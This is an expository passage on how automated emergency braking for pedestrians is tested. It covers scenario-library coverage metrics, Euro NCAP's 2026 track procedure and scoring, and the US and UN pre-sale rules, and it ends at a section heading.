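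### Four coverage measures and a motorway experiment

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four metrics. The first compares the library with the design domain, and the other three measure how much of the recorded driving the scenarios account for.

| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Does every category contain enough examples with every tag? | Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n·L·C) |
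| Time-based | Does every recorded moment belong to a scenario? | Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n·T) |
| Actor-based | Does every relevant road user take part in a scenario? | B / A |
| Actor-over-time | Do they take part for as long as they are relevant? | (1/A) · Σ [ Σ min(1, K(a, t)) / Tₐ ] |

In the tag-based measure, L is the number of tags, C is the number of categories, and N(l, c) is the number of scenarios in category c with tag l. The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each pairing of tag and category. Taking the smaller of n and N keeps a surplus in one pairing from making up for a shortage in another. In the time-based measure, T is the number of recorded moments and M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t. A is the number of relevant road users, for instance everyone within 50 m, and B is how many of those take part in at least one scenario. In the last measure,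 Tₐ is the number of moments at which road user a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include that road user at moment t. The measure counts the relevant moments at which K(a, t) is at least 1.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp tried the measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings that covers more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under study, which produced 109,986 small data sets. Software found about 237,000 scenarios in these, in ten categories. The largest category, following a vehicle at a steady speed, had 102,308 scenarios, while merging into an occupied lane had 819. The 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of the surrounding vehicles.

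Tag-based coverage was 100% when the researchers required ten examples of each pairing. The rarest pairing had 12 examples, so it would score only 0.12 if they required 100. Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the other quarter of the recorded moments, either no surrounding vehicle fitted any of the ten categories or there was no other vehicle. Actor-based coverage was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 m ahead, but it fell when the researchers also counted vehicles farther away or in other lanes.

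A tester can raise some of these scores without collecting new data. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would bring time-based coverage to 100%. Adding a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would do the same, while giving a tester almost no useful information. False detections also raise the score, because the formula counts a moment as covered even if the software misidentified the scenario.

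HighD contains only cars and trucks on motorways, so its 100% coverage doesn't measure how well pedestrian scenarios are covered. Adding pedestrians to the list would lower the tag-based score only slightly. A "pedestrian" tag with no examples in any of the ten categories would reduce coverage from 100% to 18/19, or 95%. Adding an empty "pedestrian crossing" category as well would reduce it to 180/209, or 86%. The pairs of tag and category with the fewest examples are therefore more informative than the average.

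### Judging whether there are enough recordings

A library can have examples of every category and still give a poor picture of how often each parameter value occurs. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, proposed a way to judge whether there are enough recordings for this purpose. They measure the expected squared difference between the true distribution f and the distribution f̂ estimated from n observations, added up over all parameter values:

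error(n) = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx ].

Nobody knows the true distribution, so they have to estimate the error too. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each observation and averages the bumps. The estimated error is then

J(n) = (h⁴/4) · ∫ (∇²f̂)² dx + μ/(n·hᵈ),

where h is the width of the bumps, d is the number of parameters, μ is a constant and ∇²f̂ measures how sharply the estimated distribution curves. Wide bumps blur real peaks, which increases the first term. Narrow bumps leave the estimate at the mercy of chance, which increases the second. With narrow bumps, every extra parameter makes hᵈ smaller, so the tester needs more observations to keep the error down.

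A test of the method used about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. Three parameters described each manoeuvre: average deceleration, speed lost and final speed. Reaching an error of 0.003 required about 800 manoeuvres if deceleration was independent of the other two parameters. If all three could depend on one another, it required about 28,000, ten times as many as the test had.

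The gap widens at stricter error targets. De Gelder and colleagues suggest an error of 0.01 for studying normal driving and about 0.001 for unusual cases. Extending their fitted curves to 0.001 gives about 50,000 manoeuvres with the independence assumption and on the order of ten million without it. These figures are very rough and lie far outside the range of the data, but they show how much the assumption matters. The researchers justified it by the fairly low correlation between deceleration and the other parameters, but low correlation does not prove independence. Independence would be harder to defend for a pedestrian crossing, since people may walk faster when a car is close.

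The method also assumes that every scenario belongs to one of a finite number of classes, that all scenarios in a class are described by the same parameters, and that the true distribution is smooth. De Gelder and colleagues left out braking to a standstill because it would have produced a spike at a final speed of zero, and pedestrians who stop at the kerb would create a similar spike. The method deals only with single activities such as braking. It can show that a library describes braking well, but not that a whole class of scenarios is missing. The researchers left that problem for later work.

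### Counting values, pairs and combinations

In the crossing example, five tests are enough to include every value at least once. The first test uses the first value in each row, the second uses the second value, and so on. These five tests score 100% when coverage is measured one parameter at a time.

Including every pair of values takes 25 tests. Number the values in each row from 0 to 4 and let a and b each run from 0 to 4. For each of the 25 choices of a and b, set the six parameters to

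a, b, a+b, a+2b, a+3b, a+4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by five. Any two of these six numbers determine a and b, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one test. No smaller set can work, because two parameters alone have 25 pairs of values. Including every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests. The coverage of the three sets depends heavily on what the tester counts:

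| Number of tests | Single values (30) | Pairs (375) | Triples (2,500) | Full combinations (15,625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 125 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |

The 25 tests would reveal the problem with fast pedestrians behind the van, because one of them combines a car at 60 km/h with a pedestrian at 11 km/h. At those speeds, the brake command is due before the pedestrian comes into view, whichever distance in the grid is used. But if the tester numbered the values at random, the tests would have a one-in-five chance of revealing a fault that appears only when a pedestrian 1 m tall comes into view at 1.5 m at dusk.

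Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a coverage index that counts single values. They vary five parameters: seven car speeds from 20 to 50 km/h, five speeds for the pedestrian or cyclist from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, eight approach angles, nine starting distances and six times of appearance. With equal weights, the index is the average share of values tested:

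(1/5) · (7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) = 1.0.

They describe this result as 100% coverage of the parameter space. It came from 1,024 simulated runs, 512 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist, but nine well-chosen runs would have produced the same score. The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, so the 512 runs included at most 3.4% of them. Some combinations make no sense, though. For example, a car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in 0.7 s, so a pedestrian who appears after 5 s is well behind it.

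Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as a fast car with little time to collision. This figure is more useful than the index, but harder to interpret because they don't say how many such combinations there were. Their AI-based generator scored 1.0 on the index, compared with 0.68 for handwritten scenarios and 0.82 for those built from templates, but these scores only show how many single values each method included.

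Even a perfect index measures coverage only within the chosen ranges. The car speeds stop at 50 km/h, below the speeds at which US pedestrian deaths clustered. The pedestrian speeds stop at 9 km/h, which excludes the faster pedestrians in the German reconstructions. The runs varied the lighting, but the index does not include it.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, take a weighted average of single-value coverage and pair coverage. With equal weights, and counting all pairs, the five tests in the example would score 60% and the 25 tests 100%. The researchers also check whether the requested conditions occurred, because their simulations are AI-generated and a request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars. In their main trial, 304 of 360 requests were fully successful and 56 only partly. A simpler version of this problem occurs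 on a test track if the dummy starts late and the car meets it at a different point than planned.

### Comparing scenes as graphs

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) look at how road users are arranged instead of dividing parameters into values. They represent a scene as a graph, with a node for each road user and links for four relationships: leading, following, driving in a neighbouring lane and coming the other way. Software then searches the scenes for 18 hand-defined patterns, such as a vehicle cutting in at a junction. A pattern only has to match part of a scene, so the scene can contain any number of road users.

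One study compared 17,000 scenes recorded in six US cities with 2,050 from a simulator. The study's traffic patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall. One pattern, a vehicle pulling out of the lane ahead at a junction, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Testers can use such comparisons to identify traffic that the simulator produces too rarely.

A second version of the method needs no patterns. A neural network maps each graph to a point in space so that similar scenes lie close together, and a recorded scene with no simulated scene nearby suggests a gap in the simulations. Mühlenstädt and Bause contrast their approach with StreetWise, where someone has to define each type of scenario and how to process it. Only the second version avoids this work, since the first depends on hand-made definitions much as StreetWise does.

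Neither version can yet handle pedestrian crossings, because none of the 18 patterns includes a crossing pedestrian and all four relationships describe traffic moving along lanes. Handling them would require adding a relationship for a person walking across lanes. The comparison also finds only situations that are in the recordings but not in the simulator, so it would miss any situation absent from both.

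### Situations that nobody thought to describe

The case for testing with a scenario library is strong despite these problems. *Scenario Metrics* estimates that it would take billions of kilometres of driving to show statistically that an automated vehicle is safe, and most of those kilometres would be uneventful. With a library, a tester can choose the scenario where a pedestrian crosses from behind a van, run it in the dark, and repeat it after every software update. If the result changes while everything else stays the same, the update is the likely reason.

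A library also lets other people see what has not been tested. A manufacturer can list the pairs of values it left out and explain why, whereas a total of a million test kilometres does not show which pairs were missed. Op den Camp and de Gelder want manufacturers to give authorities a table of tests for each requirement and explain how they chose the tests and how much of the design domain these cover. An authority can then question a particular omission.

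The main objection to measuring coverage this way is that it leaves out conditions nobody thought to include in the library. ADAC found that braking systems had trouble with reflective clothing, but a grid of speeds, light and heights doesn't include clothing. If every combination in the grid had been tested, its coverage would have stayed at 100% after ADAC's tests until someone added clothing. The grid also omits the posts and bins that Petersson and colleagues found near most of the crashes they examined.

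Faster labelling does little to help find new kinds of conflict. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to label driving recordings quickly, using a list of 95 types of conflict from the SHRP 2 study. Human labellers and a larger AI model provided the training examples. The small model makes it easier to find known conflicts that are rare in a data set. But its labels are only a yes or no for each type on the list, so a new kind of conflict would either get no label or be assigned to an existing type.

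In the StreetWise report, de Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a car may meet a scenario for the first time even after millions of kilometres. They address this partly by sharing more data. Manufacturers keep their recordings confidential, but they can exchange the scenarios extracted from them, which reveal neither the car's technology nor the identity of other road users. Sharing should help with situations that are rare in one country and common in another. It helps less with anything that all the partners' sensors miss or that none of their databases includes as a parameter.

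Engineers can also combine elements they have seen separately. The StreetWise report cites work at the robotaxi company Waymo that used real driving data to construct plausible scenarios nobody had recorded. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a road worker in a reflective jacket could create a scenario in which a pedestrian wears one while crossing the road at night. This extends a library well beyond its recordings, but an engineer still has to suspect that the jacket matters.

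TNO also checks whether every recorded moment belongs to at least one scenario. In principle, the moments left over point to situations that nobody has defined, and in the HighD experiment they made up a quarter of all moments. This is probably the most practical of the approaches, provided that the categories are narrow. A category as broad as "pedestrian crosses" would include every crossing, even the most unusual.

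Statistics can roughly indicate how much a scenario library is still missing. De Gelder and colleagues compared the search for new scenario classes to estimating how many species an ecologist has yet to see. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 recorded crossings include 30 classes seen only once, the chance that the next crossing belongs to a new class is about 0.3%. But the estimate reflects only the differences that the library records. If the library records only speeds, angle and light, two crossings that match on these belong to the same class, even if one of the pedestrians wore a reflective jacket and the car did not brake for that pedestrian.

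Monitoring cars after release can reveal failures to brake whose causes had no category in the scenario library. Engineers can then add the missing category and test for it, but only after people on the road have been exposed to the fault.

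## Running the track tests, with Euro NCAP's 2026 procedure as the example

On a test track, a laboratory can repeat the same concrete scenario and compare how different cars respond, but the track lacks most of the variety of real streets. Euro NCAP's rules for frontal collisions are a good example because they are public and detailed, and even include topping up the oil. They have applied since January 2026 and reached version 1.2 in July.

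### Preparing the car and the track

Euro NCAP requires a new car on new tyres of the type the manufacturer fits. The laboratory fills the tank to at least 90% and adds ballast until the driver, instruments and ballast together weigh 200 kg. If the owner can choose how early the system warns or brakes, the laboratory selects the middle setting.

The manufacturer may ask for up to 100 km of driving on ordinary roads so that the sensors can calibrate themselves. The laboratory also beds in the brakes with twenty moderate stops from 56 km/h and three hard ones from 72 km/h, then wears in the new tyres by driving in circles and weaving. It checks that the system is working with up to ten runs at low speed.

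The track must be dry, be nearly level and have good grip, with wind below 10 m/s and no rain. Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux, and the car may not drive straight towards or away from direct sun. In the standard tests, the area within 5 m of the car's path must contain no objects that could disturb the sensors, except those the scenario requires, and nothing in the background may resemble the dummy. These rules make results easier to repeat, but they remove the street clutter that Petersson and colleagues found at most crash sites.

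### What happens in one run

Robots steer the car and work the accelerator. They can follow a planned path closely because corrected satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car to within 2 cm. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, describes this as the usual equipment at the Spanish test laboratory IDIADA.

The pedestrian target is a soft dummy with moving legs, made to look like a person to both camera and radar. It stands on a low platform that either drives itself or runs on a belt. Euro NCAP approved a child version in June, according to AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026).

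In one example, an adult dummy walks from the near side at 5 km/h towards a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the planned impact is at the middle of the bumper. According to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the dummy starts 4 m from the car's centre line and reaches walking speed within the first metre. If it accelerates evenly, it sets off 3.6 s before the planned impact, when the car is 50 m away. It reaches walking speed 2.2 s before impact, and the official test period begins half a second later. With the braking figures from the stopping example, the brake command is due 1.07 s before impact.

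The robots must keep the run within narrow limits until the car warns or brakes. The car may go up to 1 km/h faster than planned but no slower, and may stray up to 5 cm to either side. The dummy's speed may be off by up to 0.2 km/h. Over 2.2 s, an error of that size would put the dummy 12 cm from its planned position, or about 7% of the width of a 1.8 m wide car. A run that breaks these limits does not count.

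Instruments record speed, position and acceleration at least 100 times a second. To find when braking began, the laboratory finds the first moment when deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then goes back to when it first passed 1 m/s². Braking that never reaches 3 m/s² therefore does not count. Once the car has slowed by 5 km/h, the robot must release the accelerator so that it does not override the braking.

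The laboratory calculates the impact speed from the position data. It draws a line through seven points around the front of the car and an imaginary box around the dummy. The impact speed is the car's speed when the line meets the box. A crossing test ends when the car stops, the car hits the dummy, or the dummy has left the car's path.

### The pedestrian scenarios

The 2026 protocol has five pedestrian scenarios. A grid cell is one combination of test parameters, such as car speed and point of impact. Day and night versions count separately.

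| Scenario | Pedestrian's speed | Car's speed | Points of impact across the car's width | Light | Grid cells | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the near side | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90% | Day and night | 60 | 1.25 |
| Adult running from the far side | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90% | Day and night | 60 | 1.25 |
| Child from behind parked cars | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 25, 50, 75% | Day and night | 36 | 2.5 |
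| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h (braking), 50–80 km/h (warning) | 10, 25, 50, 75% | Day and night | 80 | 2.5 |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90% | Day | 50 | 2.5 |

Euro NCAP gives the point of impact as a percentage of the car's width, measured from the near side. The smaller the percentage, the less time a pedestrian coming from that side has spent in front of the car before impact. In the 50 km/h example, when the brake command is due, the pedestrian is 0.59 m outside the car's path for an impact at 50%, 1.31 m outside for one at 10%, and 0.13 m inside for one at 90%. The system must therefore decide to brake much earlier in the pedestrian's approach if the car would only clip them with its near corner.

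The test with the obstructed child is harder still. A small SUV and a small family car are parked 1 m to the side of the test car, with the family car nearer the child's path. If the test car is 1.8 m wide, has its camera 1.8 m behind the bumper and drives at 50 km/h, the child's whole body comes into view about 1.4 s before an impact at 50%. That leaves the software a little over 0.3 s before the brake command is due. For an impact at 25%, the whole body comes into view about 1.1 s beforehand, almost exactly when the command is due. This fits the early trials that Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, where performance fell mainly when time was short, as in the obstructed crossing with an impact at 25%.

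In the turning tests, the car follows a prescribed curve with its indicators off, towards a pedestrian walking either back the way the car came or in the opposite direction. The car travels at up to 25 km/h in far-side turns and at 10 km/h in near-side turns. When the pedestrian is walking along the road, the night tests are run without streetlights, and the car earns the points in the warning cells if it warns the driver at least 1.7 s before impact.

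Half of the ten pedestrian points are for straight crossings, a quarter for turning cars, and a quarter for pedestrians walking along the road. These weights do not follow crash frequencies closely. In the German and Swedish data of Petersson and colleagues, turning cars accounted for 12–16% of pedestrian crashes and 4–6% of deaths. Walking along the road accounts for close to a quarter of pedestrian deaths in the US records, but a far smaller share in the German and Swedish data. A carmaker that works on turns because they are the cheapest way to raise its score may prevent fewer deaths than one that works on crossings.

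### Standard range, extended range and colours

Euro NCAP divides the grid cells into a standard range, which represents basic performance, and an extended range with somewhat harder speeds or points of impact. Of the 10 pedestrian points, 8 are for the standard range, 1 is for the extended range, and 1 is for robustness layers, Euro NCAP's term for variations added to a standard test, such as glare or a changed walking speed. These 10 points are part of the 60 for frontal collisions, out of 100 for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

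Shading in the protocol's tables separates the standard range from the extended range. For crossings, the extended range probably consists of the outer points of impact, 10% and 90%, for two reasons. A working draft that Palao and colleagues reproduce groups the positions as 10–24%, 25–75% and 76–90%. Laboratories also check the robustness variations only in the standard range, and these include impacts at 25%. If so, the daytime crossing from the near side has 18 standard cells and 12 extended ones. For turns, the protocol places the 25 km/h tests in the extended range.

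In the standard range, the score for each crossing cell depends on impact speed. From 60 km/h, the bands are:

| Impact speed | Colour | Score for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | Green | 1.00 |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 0.75 |
| Over 10, up to 20 km/h | Orange | 0.50 |
| Over 20, up to 30 km/h | Brown | 0.25 |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

The score is the average over the cells multiplied by the points available. If a car stopped in 15 of the 18 daytime near-side cells and hit the dummy at 15 km/h in the other three, all run at 60 km/h, it would get (15 + 3 × 0.5)/18 = 92% of half a point.

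Scoring impact speed is sensible, but the scoring bands do not track injury risk. A car that slows from 60 to 30 km/h earns a quarter of the cell's score, but by the formula that López Rosado and colleagues quote, most of the reduction in the risk of death comes before the car has slowed enough to earn any points. Turning tests have no intermediate bands, so a car earns points only if it stops before contact.

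The extended range is more lenient about how hard the car hits, because any colour except red gives full credit for the cell. But a car that earns less than half of the available credit scores nothing, and above that threshold the score can only be 50%, 75% or 100%. A manufacturer that links braking to driver monitoring may suppress braking in the extended range while the driver is attentive. In that case, the laboratory tests with a distracted driver or covers the monitoring sensor. A good extended-range score therefore doesn't guarantee the same braking for an attentive driver.

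### What a robustness layer changes

Euro NCAP sorts robustness layers into two groups. "Decision and control" layers change how the car or dummy moves. "Perception" layers change what the sensors have to recognise, or the conditions in which they work.

In one decision-and-control layer, a human driver takes over steering and speed from the robots 4 s before impact in a crossing test. The driver must not watch the dummy and may look at a phone or the car's screen instead, so that the small corrections resemble real driving. The other three available for crossings change the pedestrian:

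- The pedestrian moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower.
- The dummy starts 25% closer to the point of impact.
- The dummy crosses at an angle, up to 20° off its usual path.

These changes affect how the dummy is moving when the car must brake. With the shorter start and an impact at 25%, the dummy in the 50 km/h example reaches full speed only about 0.05 s before the brake command is due. If it walks at 8 km/h instead of 5 km/h, it is still accelerating at that moment, about 1.9 m outside the car's path. Euro NCAP accepts any result better than red in both cases. But with a slower or angled pedestrian, the car must do at least as well as in the standard test.

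The perception layers cover rain and fog, low sun, oncoming headlights, roadside clutter and pedestrians who look different from the dummy. To test clutter on the track, Euro NCAP specifies set-ups such as a traffic-light pole 12 cm thick, a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles or a row of four bollards, usually 1 to 1.5 m from the dummy's path. In tests where parked vehicles block the view of a child, it can swap the vehicles' order or have the child dummy walk out between them.

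Euro NCAP tried variations of this kind on four cars before adopting the layers. Palao and colleagues report that changes to the pedestrian's speed, direction or starting point tended to reduce performance more than perception changes did. Some cars that scored well in the plain version lost much of their braking performance when the testers added something as simple as traffic cones. Four cars are too few to show how common this is, and the results are only qualitative, but they do show that testing only the plain version can miss a serious weakness.

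### Predictions and random checks

Driving all 286 pedestrian cells, with repeats and layers, would take a lot of track time, so the manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell before testing starts and the laboratory checks a random sample. The manufacturer can base its prediction on simulation under Euro NCAP's virtual testing rules or submit it without evidence as a "self-claim".

Euro NCAP splits the pedestrian scenarios into ten groups for its checks. The three straight crossings and walking along the road each have a day and a night group, and the turns have one group for each walking direction. In each group, the laboratory tests three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, for a total of 50. It skips cells that the manufacturer has marked red because they score nothing.

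A cell passes if the result matches or beats the predicted colour, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. A car predicted to stop can therefore hit the dummy at just under 2 km/h and still pass. If a cell tested without a robustness layer fails, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must succeed. This rule helps a car that brakes inconsistently. A car that meets the prediction in half of all runs would pass the check 62.5% of the time, 50% on the first run and 12.5% through the repeats.

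Failed checks reduce the score for the whole range:

| Checks passed | Self-claim | Virtual testing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range: 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Standard range: 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Standard range: 1 of 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Standard range: 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Extended range: 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Extended range: 1 of 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Extended range: 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that a manufacturer claims green for 30 standard cells and that six of the claims are wrong. Thirty is probably the number of standard cells for a pedestrian walking along the road by day, if the range leaves out the impacts at 10%. The chance that three random checks miss all six wrong cells is

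(24/30) × (23/29) × (22/28) = 0.499.

The manufacturer therefore has about a 50% chance of passing every check, a 41% chance of failing exactly one and a 9% chance of failing at least two.

Whether exaggeration raises a manufacturer's score depends on how bad the six cells really are. If all six are red, an honest manufacturer would score 24/30, or 80%. One that claims green everywhere would score 100% about half the time, 67% in 41% of cases and zero otherwise. Its average would be 77%, slightly below the honest score, and it would risk getting nothing. If the six cells are really yellow, honesty gives 95%, so exaggerating lowers the score by 18 percentage points on average. The penalty therefore discourages small exaggerations most and only roughly cancels the gain from large ones.

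A manufacturer that exaggerated this much in all ten groups would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing every standard check. So the checks are good at exposing widespread exaggeration, but they are much weaker evidence about a particular cell, such as a child at 50 km/h in the dark, because the laboratory may never have tested it.

Euro NCAP checks robustness claims separately. For each scenario, it randomly picks one decision-and-control layer that the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory adds that layer to the standard-range tests. If the car does worse than it should, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the cell and runs the remaining cells without the layer. If a layer fails in two pedestrian scenarios, the manufacturer loses that layer in all pedestrian scenarios. When a manufacturer has claimed all four layers for a crossing, a false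 claim has a one-in-four chance of being picked in that scenario.

### How far a result can be repeated

Robots reproduce the approach very closely, but the result can still vary a lot when a car has barely enough room to stop. With the braking figures from the stopping example, a car at 60 km/h that brakes one camera frame too late (0.033 s at 30 frames per second) hits the dummy at 11 km/h instead of stopping. This changes the cell from green to orange, even though the car is the same.

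The permitted error in car speed can have a similar effect. If a car braked just early enough to stop before the dummy from exactly 60 km/h, the same car travelling at 61 km/h and braking at the same time to collision would hit the dummy at about 8 km/h. Braking less than 0.02 s earlier would prevent this, so a manufacturer needs only a small margin to allow for such errors.

The 2 km/h tolerance is least forgiving near zero impact speed, where a small variation decides whether the car touches the dummy. At a deceleration of 9 m/s², a car that hits the dummy at 2 km/h needed another 1.7 cm to stop, which is less than the 3 cm accuracy that Euro NCAP requires of position measurements. At the boundary between brown and red, the same 2 km/h corresponds to about 53 cm of braking distance.

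Euro NCAP introduced the tolerance because results can differ between laboratories, manufacturers' own tests and simulations, but its protocol gives no figure for the differences. The four-car trial offers some evidence about variation between runs, because Palao and colleagues graded each change by whether it affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs. They did not compare the same car at two laboratories, and Perez and colleagues ran all their tests at one proving ground with the same tools. Without a comparison between laboratories, a difference of one colour in a single cell is weak evidence that one car is better than another, while a consistent difference across many cells is much more convincing.

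### Tuning for the test and trusting the manufacturer

When a public test uses fixed speeds and positions, manufacturers have an incentive to tune their systems to those points. The 2026 rules make this harder because the manufacturer has to predict the results for hundreds of cells without knowing which ones the laboratory will drive. AB Dynamics, which sells test equipment and so benefits from more testing, counts over 1,200 variations across all driver assistance tests, compared with about 600 in the previous cycle. Tuning a system to that many variations is closer to making it work in general.

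Robustness earns few points. In the scenario where an adult crosses from the near side, the ten robustness layers are together worth 0.125 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, or 0.0125 points each. A manufacturer could reasonably decide not to claim a difficult layer. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can still get a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and they expect later protocols to give robustness more weight.

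Laboratories also add only one layer at a time, so they don't test combinations such as a fast pedestrian coming out from behind a row of bollards.

Most of the robustness point depends on evidence from the manufacturer, because the perception layers account for about 0.68 of it and the laboratory doesn't routinely check any of them. Euro NCAP may order a track test for some layers, such as clutter or oncoming headlights, but has no such test for rain, low sun or a pedestrian's appearance. Perez and colleagues explain that appearance is difficult to test because manufacturers train their software on real people, whom the standard dummy is designed to resemble. If testers change the dummy's appearance and the car fails to brake, they can't be sure that the car would also miss a real person dressed that way.

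Manufacturers therefore submit recordings from real roads. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each layer and type of road user, showing how the software classified what it detected. The template also has fields for distance driven, detection rate and false braking, but manufacturers may leave some blank, for example if the figures are commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP looks for reasonable efforts to validate the system but sets no minimum detection rate. It accepts some loss of performance as long as the function remains at least partly available.

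Three successful clips show that the software can recognise a pedestrian in the rain, but not how often it fails to, especially since the manufacturer chooses the clips. A correct label on a pedestrian also does not prove that the car would have braked in time. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers and call the arrangement transitional. The clips are still better than no evidence, because a laboratory cannot produce low sun or fog on demand. But a robustness claim about weather deserves much less trust than a green cell that the laboratory has tested on the track.

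## What the law requires before sale

A car must meet legal requirements before a manufacturer can sell it, but it does not need any pedestrian points from Euro NCAP. The European Union already requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in one fairly simple test. The United States adopted much harder tests in May 2024 for vehicles built from September 2029. Manufacturers challenged the rule in court, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing it by two years.

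### Who decides that a car complies

Under US self-certification, the manufacturer decides what evidence it needs before declaring that a car meets every Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). If NHTSA later buys the same model and it fails a test in one of these standards, the manufacturer may have to recall every vehicle with the fault.

Under European type approval, a technical service tests a sample vehicle for the approval authority. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval.

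An American manufacturer must therefore be confident that any car NHTSA picks would pass any test run it chooses. A European manufacturer needs its vehicle to pass an agreed set of runs, and later production must match the approved vehicle.

### The pedestrian tests

The American standard is FMVSS 127, which covers cars, SUVs, vans and pickups up to 10,000 pounds. Europe uses UN Regulation 152. The table gives points of impact as percentages of the car's width, measured from the side the pedestrian comes from or, for a pedestrian in the lane, from the near side.

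| Rule and situation | Pedestrian's speed | Car's speed | Point of impact | Light | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: adult crossing from the right | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 25% | Day | No contact |
| US: adult crossing from the right | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 50% | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | No contact |
| US: child from behind parked cars | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | 50% | Day | No contact |
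| US: adult running from the left | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 50% | Day | No contact |
| US: adult standing in the lane | 0 km/h | 10–55 km/h | 25% | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | No contact |
| US: adult walking away in the lane | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | 25% | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | No contact |
| UN Regulation 152: pedestrian crossing | 5 km/h | 20–60 km/h | About 50% | Day | No contact at lower speeds, a limited impact speed at higher ones |

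In the American night tests, the car's headlights are practically the only light on the track. This matters because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's final rule of May 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

NHTSA can pick any car speed within the ranges, so a manufacturer cannot tune its system to speeds in steps of 10 km/h. But the pedestrian's speed is fixed, and neither rule includes a turning car. NHTSA's standard therefore omits two of the four scenarios that Yanagisawa and colleagues chose for the agency. Those two accounted for only about 2% of the harm in their data, so omitting them is easier to defend than omitting tests in darkness would have been.

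Beyond its tests, FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake automatically for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h when a collision is imminent, as NHTSA (2024) explained in its answer to manufacturers' petitions. The fastest pedestrian test is at 65 km/h. Between 65 and 73 km/h, the system must operate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", and it declined. US pedestrian deaths cluster at about 56 to 72 km/h, which includes most of this untested range.

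### How many failures each rule allows

The American rule allows no failed runs. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to accept a car that passed, for example, five runs out of seven, and pointed out that the US standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated attempts. NHTSA refused because, it said, the two kinds of testing are different and a single-run requirement is practicable. It also set no limit on how many tests it may run on one car.

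The table contains 12 American combinations of situation, impact point and light. If NHTSA tested each at five speeds, it would make 60 runs. A car with a 99% chance of avoiding contact in each independent run would pass all 60 only 55% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per run, it would do so 94% of the time. Real failures would probably cluster in the hardest tests, but a manufacturer would still need a system that almost never touches the dummy.

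The manufacturers' proposed five-out-of-seven rule would have been much more lenient. A car that hit the dummy in one run in ten would pass a given test 97% of the time, and one that hit it in one run in five would pass 85% of the time. Allowing one repeat would have accounted for a stray gust or a badly timed dummy without letting through a system that often fails.

UN Regulation 152 comes closer to that compromise. The laboratory runs each combination of speed and vehicle load twice, and if one run fails, it may repeat it once. The car needs two successful runs for each combination, and no more than 10% of all pedestrian runs may fail. If the laboratory tests three speeds at two loads, it plans 12 runs. One failure and a successful repeat give a failure rate of 1 in 13, or 8%, which is within the limit, but two failures and two repeats give 2 in 14, or 14%, which exceeds it. A car that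 succeeds in 99% of runs would pass about 99% of the time, and one that succeeds in 90% of runs would pass about 62% of the time.

### What the car may still hit in Europe

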